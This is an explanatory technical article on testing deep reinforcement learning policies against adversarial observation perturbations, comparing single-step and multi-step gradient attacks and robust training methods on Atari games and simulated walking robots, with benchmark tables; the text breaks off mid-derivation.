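# Measuring the robustness of reinforcement learning policies with multi-step gradient attacks

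## Policies, perturbed observations and the reward that remains

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn which sequence of actions to take. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Neural networks have a well-documented weakness in that a change to the input that a person would hardly notice can change the output completely. A robustness test measures this weakness. The tester alters the trained network's observations within a fixed limit as it performs its task, and records how much reward it still earns. To find a harmful alteration, the tester usually computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the output would change with a small change to each number in the input. A multi-step gradient attack computes a gradient and alters the input several times in succession for the same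 observation.

### Pong as a learning problem

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the first deep learning model to learn control directly from raw images. One of its seven test games was Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console. The learning program moves the right-hand paddle, and the game's built-in opponent moves the left.

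At each time step of a game, the program receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The observation is a processed picture of the screen. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the last four frames so that the input shows which way the ball is moving. Each observation therefore contains 28,224 numbers. The network had no access to the true state of the game, which is stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory.

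The Farama Foundation's documentation for the standard software version of *Pong* lists six actions. Kos and Song (2017) tried each one in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* and confirmed that several are duplicates, so the six amount to moving up, moving down and doing nothing. The reward is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 at all other time steps. An episode is one full game, won by the first side to reach 21 points, so its total reward lies between −21 and +21.

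A policy is the function that turns an observation into an action. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, written π(a|s). In the Atari experiments, a policy is one network trained for one game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the architecture and training procedure were the same across games, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. Likewise, a robustness figure applies to a particular network on a particular task.

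Most of the attacks below depend on estimates of future reward. The Q-value of an action is the total reward that the program can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for a little less:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. "Down" has a much higher Q-value than "up" when the ball is about to pass below the paddle, but the two values are almost equal when the ball is on the far side of the screen. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues learns to output one Q-value per action, and the policy takes the action with the largest Q-value.

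Other algorithms, such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), train a network that outputs action probabilities directly. A3C also trains a critic, which predicts future reward from the current state. In other algorithms, the critic rates an action in a state, as a Q-value does. A separate critic is not used to choose actions after training, but an attacker can still use it to estimate which actions would do damage.

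### A false observation and a true state

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard model of the test. The attacker gives the policy a false version, ν(s), of the true state s. The policy draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), and the environment applies that action to s. In Pong, the attacker may recolour pixels so that the network responds as if the ball were lower than it is. This doesn't alter the ball's actual course, and the attacker cannot change the score directly.

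A false observation can therefore affect the rest of the episode only if it changes the action, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. An attacker who alters the environment's dynamics, for example by changing the speed of the cars around a self-driving one, affects everything that follows whatever the policy does. A test with perturbed observations does not cover attacks on the dynamics, or the attacks on the actions, the reward function and the model itself that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also list in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

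Without a limit the attacker could blank out the screen, and the test would show nothing of interest. Zhang and colleagues require ν(s) to lie in a set B(s) of permitted observations. In practice B(s) is usually everything within a distance ε of s in the maximum norm:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The maximum norm is the largest change to any single input, so the attacker may change all 28,224 inputs at once as long as none changes by more than the budget ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 is one brightness level of an ordinary 8-bit image.

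The notation uses s for both the state and the policy's input, but in Atari the input is a stack of frames, and each frame appears in it at four successive time steps. An attacker who perturbs the whole stack afresh each time can show the network four different versions of the same frame. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) uses a stricter rule, under which the attacker cannot change frames that are already in the stack. Two tests with the same ε can therefore differ in how much they restrict the attacker.

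### Two meanings of "multi-step"

The steps in a "multi-step attack" are gradient steps, all taken within a single time step of the game. The attacker computes a gradient at the original observation, changes the observation slightly, and repeats the process from the changed version. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual procedure, also projects the result back into B(s) whenever a step leaves it. The policy receives only the final version.

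An attack can also last for many time steps of the episode. Most tests run a new multi-step search on every observation in the episode. The number of gradient steps per observation is independent of the number of time steps attacked. Over a game of 1,000 time steps, an attack with one gradient step per observation computes 1,000 gradients and is still a single-step attack, while ten-step PGD computes 10,000.

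In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) gave the name "uniform attack" to attacking at every time step, which they criticised as wasteful. In one of their Pong examples, a small perturbation at time step 84, when the ball was near the paddle, changed the policy's action from up to down and the paddle missed. A perturbation at time step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward. They therefore attacked only when the policy strongly preferred its best action to its worst. On five Atari games, this reduced the reward as much as the uniform attack did, with about a quarter as many perturbations.

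Kos and Song found the same with an A3C policy for Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, did much less damage than perturbing about 120 times at moments when the critic predicted a high reward. A tester measuring robustness does not need stealth, however, and can attack at every time step to avoid guessing which moments matter. Such an attack still does not plan ahead, because the search on each observation ignores the searches before and after it.

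### The single-step attack of 2017

The method behind the first tests came from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every input number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ the network's weights, y the label or output used in the loss, J the loss the attacker wants to raise, and η the perturbation added to x. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component.

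Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear function w·x to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. If the input has n numbers and the weights have average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the size of the input even when ε is fixed. For an Atari input with ε = 0.001, the shift is about 28m, the same as turning 28 pixels of average weight from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

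In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM to policies trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Game frames don't come with correct actions the way a classifier's test images come with correct labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy plays well and treated its preferred action as the correct one. The loss J is then the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a distribution with all its weight on the preferred action. Raising J makes the policy less likely to choose that action.

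For DQN this loss gives no usable gradient. A DQN policy puts weight 1 on the action with the largest Q-value and 0 on the rest. A tiny change to a pixel shifts the Q-values a little, but almost always the same action stays on top, the weights stay exactly as they were, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax:

y(a) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

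This yields positive weights that add up to 1 and vary smoothly with the image. If a₁ is the preferred action, the loss becomes

J = −log y(a₁) = −Q(x, a₁) + log Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

and its gradient is Σ_b y(b)∇Q(x, b) − ∇Q(x, a₁). A step along it lowers the Q-value of the preferred action relative to a weighted average of all the Q-values. The softmax serves only to compute the perturbation; during play the policy still takes the action with the largest Q-value.

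Huang and colleagues trained five networks for each pairing of game and algorithm from different random initializations, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the total reward over ten episodes. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies. In many cases, a perturbation of at most ε = 0.001 in the maximum norm cut the reward by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable to such perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

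A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so rounding the image back to 8 bits removes it. An attacker could deliver it only by altering the network's input after the pixel values have been converted to real numbers. The result is therefore strong evidence about how the networks respond to their inputs, but it is only weak evidence about what an attacker could do by tampering with a screen or a camera.

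Kos and Song also found that FGSM degraded a Pong policy at far lower perturbation levels than random noise did. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, while noise of up to 0.05 degraded the policy severely.

Huang and colleagues also tried other norms. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, they allowed a total of ε times the number of inputs. At ε = 0.001, this again equals about 28 full-range pixel changes, but the attacker can concentrate them where they do the most harm. This version caused the largest losses for equal ε, so a budget means little unless the norm is also given. In one Pong frame, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the paddle missed.

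*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal, and describes a refinement that takes several smaller steps and clips the result to the same ε. The refinement gave better results on image classifiers. A policy that withstands FGSM may therefore fail against an attacker who computes a few more gradients on the same observation.

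### Knowing the policy and guessing it

Most of these figures come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the policy's weights and can compute its gradients. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers without that knowledge, who computed perturbations on one policy and relied on them transferring to another that had learned the same game. These attacks were somewhat less effective than white-box attacks when both policies were trained with the same algorithm, and less effective still when the algorithms differed. Attacks across algorithms still reduced reward significantly on most games, especially at larger budgets.

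Behzadan and Munir (2017) had used transfer slightly earlier, for a different purpose, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. Their attacker trains a replica of a DQN that is still learning Pong and uses perturbations from the replica to steer what the original learns. Huang and colleagues attacked policies that had finished training, and later robustness tests do the same.

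Black-box attacks have improved since. *SEBA* (2025) describes one that queries the target policy only while the attack is being trained. Against Rainbow, a successor to DQN, it lowered the average reward from 34 to 10 on the game Freeway and from 8,858 to 982 on Alien. PA-AD, an attack with full access to the gradients, lowered reward further overall. Someone who measures their own policy has its weights and little reason not to use them, since a policy can withstand transferred perturbations simply because the attacker's substitute was a poor match.

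### Reward with and without the attack

Three quantities summarise such a test.

- Clean reward is the average total reward per episode without an attack.
- Attacked reward is the average total reward per episode under a stated attack and budget.
- The retained fraction is attacked reward divided by clean reward.

On Freeway, *SEBA* left Rainbow with 10/34 of its original reward, or about 29 per cent. The benchmarks also use other measures, such as the share of actions that change, but a changed action does not necessarily reduce the reward. In Pong, for example, a perturbation may switch the policy between two actions that both move the paddle up.

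The reward a policy receives under attack depends on the attack used. Zhang and colleagues define the worst case as the minimum over every ν that stays within B(s), so the worst-case reward is the lowest expected reward that any attacker within the budget could force. A real attack searches only part of that space. Apart from sampling error, the resulting reward is at least the worst-case reward, so a weak attack makes a policy look more robust than it is.

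The retained fraction also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Zhang and colleagues report a DQN policy for Pong that scored 21 without an attack and −21 under ten-step PGD, a retained fraction of −1. Adding 21 points to every total changes these scores to 42 and 0, and the fraction to 0. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm task with negative rewards, the strongest attack lowered an ordinary policy's reward from −4.37 to −27.87. The retained fraction is about 6.4, which looks like an improvement, so on such tasks only the two rewards themselves are informative.

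Even when rewards are positive, a poor policy can retain a high fraction of its reward under attack. Zhang and colleagues constructed an environment with three states in which the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who presents the first state as the second, and the other two as the first, makes this policy choose the wrong action in every state, and its reward falls to zero. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random is unaffected by the attack, so its retained fraction is 1, although it earns less than the best policy when there is no attack.

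## Four Atari games under 10 and 50 gradient steps

Zhang and colleagues tested their Atari policies on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. They attacked every observation with ten-step PGD, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level. Later papers kept the same four games and much of the same setup, so their figures are fairly easy to compare, though they still depend on several attack settings.

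### From the true image to the false one

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) gives a numbered algorithm for applying PGD to a policy. The version below follows it, with the loss that Zhang and colleagues use. The attacker runs it at each time step.

1. Feed the true observation s to the network and note the preferred action a*.
2. Pick a starting image x₀ at random within the permitted set B(s).
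3. Compute the loss at the current image, L(x) = −log y(a*), with the same softmax weight y as in the single-step attack.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, leaving the network's weights alone.
5. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
6. If a pixel is now more than ε from its true value, return it to the nearest permitted value.
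7. Repeat lines 3 to 6 until K gradient steps are complete.
8. Give the final image to the policy, which chooses an action.

In one formula, lines 3 to 6 are

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ)) )

In the maximum norm, the projection treats each pixel separately. With ε = 1/255, or about 0.0039, a pixel with a true value of 0.4 may lie between 0.3961 and 0.4039. The projection moves a value of 0.4050 back to 0.4039. Other norms need a different projection. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library of attacks and defences, uses the maximum norm for policies with discrete actions and the Euclidean norm for policies with continuous actions.

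The effect of the number of gradient steps K depends on the step size α. Zhang and colleagues typically set α = ε/K, so at K = 10 each step moves a pixel by a tenth of a brightness level. A pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. If the sign reverses for three of them, the pixel moves seven steps one way and three back, ending 0.4ε from its original value. With this step size, a search that starts at the true image never leaves the budget, so the projection has no effect. Raising K from 10 to 50 makes each step smaller but doesn't change the total length of the path. An attacker who chooses a larger α can cross the permitted set several times, and then needs the projection to stay within it.

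The two papers also differ in line 2, where Zhang and colleagues start from the true observation. This works because the loss in line 3 can normally rise from there. It would not work with a loss that measures how far the network's output has moved from its original value. That distance is at its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so the gradient is also zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. When Zhang and colleagues need such a loss for other kinds of policy, they add random noise to each step.

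A random start also lets the attacker repeat the search from several starting images and keep the result with the highest loss. These restarts help when the gradients near the true image are misleading. Repeating the search from a fixed start would return the same result each time.

The computation per time step grows linearly with K. Each gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the policy needs another forward pass to act on the final image. Ten-step PGD from the true image therefore takes eleven forward and ten backward passes, compared with one forward pass for an unattacked policy. Fifty episodes of 1,000 time steps require 500,000 gradients at K = 10 and 2.5 million at K = 50, and R restarts multiply either number by R. The time steps of one episode must run in sequence because each observation depends on the previous action, but separate episodes can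 run in parallel.

The attack is untargeted, so the attacker accepts any action other than a*, including one that is nearly as good. Wang compared this loss with two others, using seven gradient steps on policies for Boxing, Space Invaders and Carnival. One raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, and the other shifts probability towards all the actions that are unlikely under the unperturbed policy. All three losses severely reduced the performance of ordinary policies, while random perturbations within the same budget did not. Against policies that had trained under attack, the choice of loss made little difference on Boxing, but on Space Invaders the loss that favours unlikely actions lowered the reward significantly more than the other two.

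### One long step and several short ones

A one-dimensional example illustrates why extra gradient steps can matter. Suppose that the whole image changes along a single line, and let u be the size of the perturbation as a share of ε. The preferred action's lead is its Q-value minus that of the best alternative, so the policy changes its action when the lead drops below zero. Let the lead be

lead(u) = 1 − 3u, for u from 0 to 0.5

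lead(u) = −0.5 + 2.6(u − 0.5), for u from 0.5 to 1

The lead falls from 1 to −0.5 at the halfway point and then climbs to 0.8 at the edge of the budget. Any u between about 0.33 and 0.69 changes the action.

A single-step attacker computes a slope of −3 at u = 0 and takes the full step to u = 1. The lead there is 0.8, so the policy keeps its action. A tester who stopped here would record no damage, although perturbations along more than a third of the line are harmful.

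Two steps of 0.25 succeed. The first reduces the lead to 0.25. The slope is still −3, so the second step, to u = 0.5, reduces the lead to −0.5 and changes the action.

Two steps of 0.5, the size that the ε/K rule gives for K = 2, fail even though they pass through the same point. The first step lands on the bend at u = 0.5, where the software must use the slope of one side or the other. The second step then goes either on to u = 1 or back to u = 0, and the lead is positive at both. The attack would have succeeded if it had kept the best image found along the way, but the standard formula returns the last one.

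With ten steps of 0.1, the attacker reaches the bend on the fifth step and then moves back and forth around it. The search ends at u = 0.4 or 0.6, with a lead of −0.20 or −0.24. Fifty steps of 0.02 end at 0.48 or 0.52, with a lead of about −0.44 or −0.45. The longer search gets closer to the minimum, but a DQN policy takes the action with the largest Q-value, so it makes the same mistake and earns the same reward in both cases. The reward has therefore converged at ten steps, even though the loss has not. The deeper minimum could still matter for a stochastic policy, because it makes the preferred action less likely.

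The initial lead of 1 gave little protection because the slope was so steep, and ordinary networks don't limit the slope. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built a limit into the network so that no action's score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. Within a budget of ε, the preferred action's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε is safe.

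### Plain DQN and SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues trained each network for six million frames and averaged its reward over 50 episodes. They gave the network one image at a time instead of a stack of four, so the attacker could not show it several versions of the same frame. The games were Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. In Freeway, the player earns a point each time a chicken crosses a busy road. In BankHeist, the player drives a getaway car, and in RoadRunner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it.

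Ten-step PGD cut the plain DQN policies' average reward from 21 to −21 on Pong, from 34 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist. An average of −21 means that the Pong policy lost every point in all 50 games. Li, Zhang and colleagues later ran the same attack on plain DQN in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), and the policy's reward on RoadRunner fell from 41,492 to 0.

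Zhang and colleagues compared these policies with SA-DQN, short for state-adversarial DQN. It adds a regulariser, a penalty term, to the ordinary training loss:

R = Σₛ max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The difference in square brackets is the network's value for another action minus its value for the preferred action, both computed on the perturbed image ŝ. The inner maximum is the largest such difference over all perturbations within the budget and all other actions. Training lowers the penalty until the preferred action's value exceeds every other action's by at least c, a small positive constant, for every perturbation within the budget. The penalty then stays at −c, so widening the gap further does not reduce it.

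The motivation is a theorem that limits how much value the worst attacker can take away. The limit is a constant multiplied by the largest change that a perturbation can cause in the action probabilities. For a DQN policy, this change is 0 if no perturbation can change any action, so the theorem guarantees that the policy loses nothing. If even one action can change, it is 1, and the limit equals the constant. With the discount factor of 0.99 and the clipped rewards of these experiments, the constant is 19,802, which is too large to be useful because the discounted reward of any policy lies between −100 and 100. It therefore takes experiments to find out how much reward SA-DQN keeps in practice.

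Training SA-DQN requires finding the worst ŝ, which Zhang and colleagues handled in two ways. One version uses PGD, which can miss the worst perturbation and so may underestimate the penalty. The other uses a convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on the rival's lead anywhere in the budget, so lowering that limit also lowers the true worst case. Training on one graphics card took roughly 15 hours for plain DQN and 40 to 50 hours for SA-DQN.

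The table gives clean reward followed by attacked reward at ε = 1/255. The attack took ten gradient steps except in the last row.

| Policy | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, half of training frames attacked | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 34,032 → 20,402 |
| SA-DQN (convex relaxation) | 21.0 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 44,638 → 44,732 |
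| Imitation learning, 4-step attack | 19.7 → 18.1 | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 | 12,107 → 5,753 |

Attacking the network during training did not help on its own. The resulting policies played worse than plain DQN when not attacked and still collapsed when attacked. Under attack, the PGD version of SA-DQN kept all of its clean reward on Pong, 70 per cent on Freeway, 81 per cent on BankHeist and 60 per cent on RoadRunner. The convex version kept practically all of its clean reward on all four games, but on Freeway that clean reward was only 30, four points below plain DQN's.

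A policy trained against PGD may learn to resist the perturbations that PGD finds while remaining vulnerable to others. Li and colleagues provide a partial check. They retested the released SA-DQN policies with ten-step PGD and a second attack, MinBest, which they trace to the 2017 experiments of Huang and colleagues. Under PGD, the PGD-trained policies earned 23.4 on Freeway, 966 on BankHeist and 20,482 on RoadRunner, close to the original figures. At this budget, MinBest exposed no large weakness that PGD had missed. It lowered the Freeway reward slightly further, to 21.1, and reduced the reward less than PGD did on the other two games.

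### Fifty steps for one policy, four for another

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 gradient steps on their most robust policies, those from the convex version, to check whether ten steps had been enough. The rewards were 21.0 on Pong, 30.0 on Freeway, 1,235 on BankHeist and 44,678 on RoadRunner, nearly identical to those with ten steps.

Extra gradient steps were most likely to strengthen the attack on RoadRunner. On Pong and Freeway, Zhang and colleagues had already proved that no perturbation within the budget could change any action in the test episodes, so extra steps could not help. Their proofs covered 98 per cent of the actions on BankHeist but only 47.5 per cent on RoadRunner.

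The mean RoadRunner rewards at 10 and 50 steps differ by 54 points, but individual episodes vary widely, with standard deviations of about 8,060 and 6,950. With 50 episodes at each setting, the standard error of the difference is about 1,500. The experiment can therefore rule out a further loss of more than about 3,000 points, or 7 per cent of the reward, with roughly 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out a smaller loss.

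The step-size rule also limits what the comparison can detect. If the 50-step runs used α = ε/50, both attacks started from the same image and could move the same total distance from it. Their agreement is good evidence that ten steps were fine enough for this path, but weaker evidence about perturbations elsewhere in the budget. Zhang and colleagues report no 50-step results for the PGD version of SA-DQN, which had lost more reward at ten steps.

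The imitation-learning results in the last row of the table came from Fischer, Mirman and Vechev, who had tested their policies with only four gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues copied these figures and noted that the attack was weaker. The mismatch favours the imitation-learning policies, since more steps would probably have lowered their rewards. This strengthens the case for SA-DQN on Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner, where it earned higher rewards under the harder test. On Freeway, the imitation-learning policy scored 32.5 after four steps, while the convex version of SA-DQN scored 30.0 after ten or fifty, so the order might change if both faced the same attack.

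On BankHeist, the imitation-learning policy kept 80 per cent of its unattacked score under four gradient steps, and the PGD version of SA-DQN kept 81 per cent under ten. Despite these similar fractions, the imitation-learning policy earned 191 points under attack and SA-DQN earned 1,006.

### Newer policies and larger budgets

Much of the work from 2026 uses other attacks or tasks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes Pong among six Atari games, but its attack is a trained network that takes earlier time steps into account. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use small grid worlds and CartPole, a pole-balancing task, rather than Atari games. Li and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison on the original four games.

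Li and colleagues measured SA-DQN alongside three later methods. RADIAL-DQN builds its training penalty from proven limits on the network's outputs, and WocaR-DQN also estimates the lowest reward that an attacker could force. CAR-DQN, their own method, trains the network on the largest error in its Q-values that any perturbation within the budget can cause. All four methods used ε = 1/255 in training. Li and colleagues used the released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN policies but had to retrain WocaR-DQN. Its official version runs the games through different software, so scores from the original papers would not have been comparable even for games with the same name.

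At 1/255, the test no longer separates the best methods. The convex-relaxation versions of all four methods kept at least 96 per cent of their clean reward on every game, under both ten-step PGD and MinBest. CAR-DQN had the highest rewards under attack on BankHeist and RoadRunner, at 1,348 and 49,456 under PGD. Its clean reward on RoadRunner was also higher than plain DQN's, at 49,398 against 41,492. This higher score gives only limited support to Li and colleagues' argument that robustness need not reduce clean performance, because CAR-DQN started from a trained DQN network and then trained for another 4.5 million steps.

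The differences reappear at larger budgets. The next table gives clean reward followed by attacked reward at ε = 5/255, where attacked reward is the lower of the PGD and MinBest results.

| Policy (convex relaxation) | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 21.0 → −19.6 | 30.0 → 27.7 | 1,236 → 1,030 | 46,372 → 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 → 4.9 | 33.1 → 29.0 | 1,342 → 733 | 46,224 → 23,248 |
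| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 → 20.6 | 30.8 → 29.0 | 1,315 → 1,041 | 43,686 → 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.2 → 27.6 | 1,350 → 1,191 | 49,398 → 15,592 |

No method leads on every game. CAR-DQN comes first on Pong and BankHeist, but on RoadRunner it retains 32 per cent of its clean reward, compared with 50 per cent for RADIAL-DQN. SA-DQN, which keeps a perfect score on Pong at 1/255, loses nearly every point at 5/255. The PGD version of SA-DQN already fails at 3/255, scoring −19.4 on Pong and 0 on RoadRunner. The fraction of reward a method retains at its training budget is therefore a poor guide to how well it performs when the budget is a few brightness levels larger.

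RADIAL-DQN's results also show that ten-step PGD can miss damage that is possible within its own perturbation budget. On Pong at 5/255, the policy kept all 21 points under PGD but only 4.9 under MinBest, so under PGD alone it would have tied with CAR-DQN. On BankHeist, it earned 1,093 under PGD and 733 under MinBest. On RoadRunner, however, PGD did more harm than MinBest to all four policies.

Freeway can be misleading in another way. Li and colleagues trained one comparison policy there with a different error measure and no protection against attacks. It scored 21.8 without an attack, 21.7 under PGD and 22.1 under MinBest, so it appears almost perfectly robust. But it may have learned to keep moving up whatever it saw, and it scored about a third less than the best policies.

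The highest Freeway reward at a very large budget comes from DP-DQN, which first passes each observation through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. Under PGD, it averaged 30.0 points over ten runs at 1/255 and 29.0 at 15/255, compared with 34.1 for plain DQN without an attack. Even at 15/255, PGD changed only about 3 per cent of the policy's actions. Sun and colleagues attribute such results largely to a weakness of the attacks. PGD adds noise, which the diffusion model can remove, but it hardly alters what the image depicts, such as the position of a car on the road.

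## Simulated walking robots: how the attack's objective changes the result

An attack on a Pong policy succeeds at a given time step if the paddle makes a different move. Success is harder to define for a walking robot, because its policy outputs a number for the force at each joint, and almost any perturbation changes those numbers a little. The attacker therefore needs an objective, a score that ranks the possible changes, and uses each gradient step to try to raise it. Zhang and colleagues attacked the same trained policies with several objectives at the same budget. On one robot, the retained fraction was 99 per cent with one objective and 20 per cent with another.

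### Three robots and five attacks

The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d a pair of legs and Humanoid a full body, and each earns reward mainly for moving forward without falling. The policy receives measurements such as joint angles and speeds instead of an image, with 11 for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and 376 for Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues normalised the measurements before applying the budget, so ε = 0.05 lets the attacker shift each one by up to about a twentieth of its usual spread.

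The policies were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO. The network computes a mean action μ(s), and the policy draws its action from a Gaussian with that mean and a covariance Σ that is the same in every state. Like A3C, PPO trains a critic, V(s).

For each robot, the table gives the average reward of one plain PPO policy over 50 episodes. The budget was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two.

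| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic attack | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa (RS) | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| RS and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Walker2d, the policy kept 99 per cent of its clean reward under the critic attack, 97 per cent under MAD and 20 per cent under RS. Neither of the first two attacks did noticeably more damage than random noise, and a tester who had run only those two would have called the policy robust.

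MAD was far more effective on Humanoid, where it cut the reward to 22 per cent of its clean level. The critic attack did no damage. Average rewards under the critic attack and random noise were higher than the clean reward, probably because a few early falls lowered the clean average. Clean rewards had a standard deviation of 1,074 points, compared with 119 under the critic attack and 87 under random noise.

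The Walker2d result does not depend on one unusual policy, because Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained 17 policies with each method and reported the median performance in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. Plain PPO earned a reward of 4,662 on Walker2d without an attack, 4,584 under the critic attack, 4,507 under MAD and 1,062 under RS. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, MAD lowered the reward from 5,048 to 918 and RS lowered it to 1,049. The difference between MAD and RS on HalfCheetah is small enough to be chance.

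### The value of a state the robot is not in

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the critic attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. They defined an attack as a perturbation that makes the policy more likely to take the worst action in its current state, the one with the lowest Q-value. For robots, they used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a deterministic policy and a critic Q(s, a). Their attacker computes one gradient of the critic, tries several random distances along it, and keeps the false observation whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value in the true state.

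The gradient in this procedure has two parts:

∇ₛ Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂s)

The product on the right describes how the perturbation changes the action and how that action changes the value. The term ∂Q/∂s describes how the value would change if the robot really were in a different state, which a false observation cannot bring about. Zhang and colleagues removed this term by holding the critic's state input at the true state s⁰:

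xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ Q(s⁰, π(xₖ))) )

The policy receives the perturbed observation xₖ, while the critic evaluates the resulting action in the robot's true state. Zhang and colleagues found this corrected form more successful. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea in a single-step attack, which passes the critic's gradient back through the policy and keeps the critic's observation fixed.

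Pattanaik and colleagues had partly avoided the problem by choosing among their candidates according to the Q-value in the true state. They also tried a multi-step version that took as many gradient steps as the other version had candidates, then used the last point. On two simple tasks with discrete actions, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, the multi-step version did less damage than trying random perturbations and keeping the best. A plausible reason is that it never compared its last point with the earlier ones.

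PPO has no Q-function, so the critic attack in the table uses V instead. It searches for the false observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ), which is the value of actually being in ŝ. But the damage depends on the value of taking the action π(ŝ) in the true state.

Suppose a car is on a straight, open road and the attacker can choose between two false observations. The first shows the car near a cliff edge, where V is low, say 20. The policy responds by steering gently away, which is almost harmless on the open road, so the Q-value of that action in the true state is 95. The second shows a safe bend, where V is 90. The policy responds by turning the wheel, which takes the car off the road, so the Q-value of that action in the true state is 10. An attacker who minimises V would choose the cliff observation, which does almost no harm.

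Zhang and colleagues point out this mismatch themselves. The 99 per cent retained on Walker2d is weak evidence of robustness because the attack did not search for harmful actions.

### The largest change in the action

MAD needs no critic. It looks for the perturbation that changes the policy's action distribution most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance, it simplifies to

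KL = ½ (μ(x) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x) − μ(s))

This is a squared distance between the mean actions at the perturbed observation x and the true observation s. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to joints that the policy controls precisely. A shift of 0.3 at a joint with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.18 to the divergence, while a shift of 0.1 at a joint with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.5.

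The gradient of this objective with respect to x is

J(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x) − μ(s))

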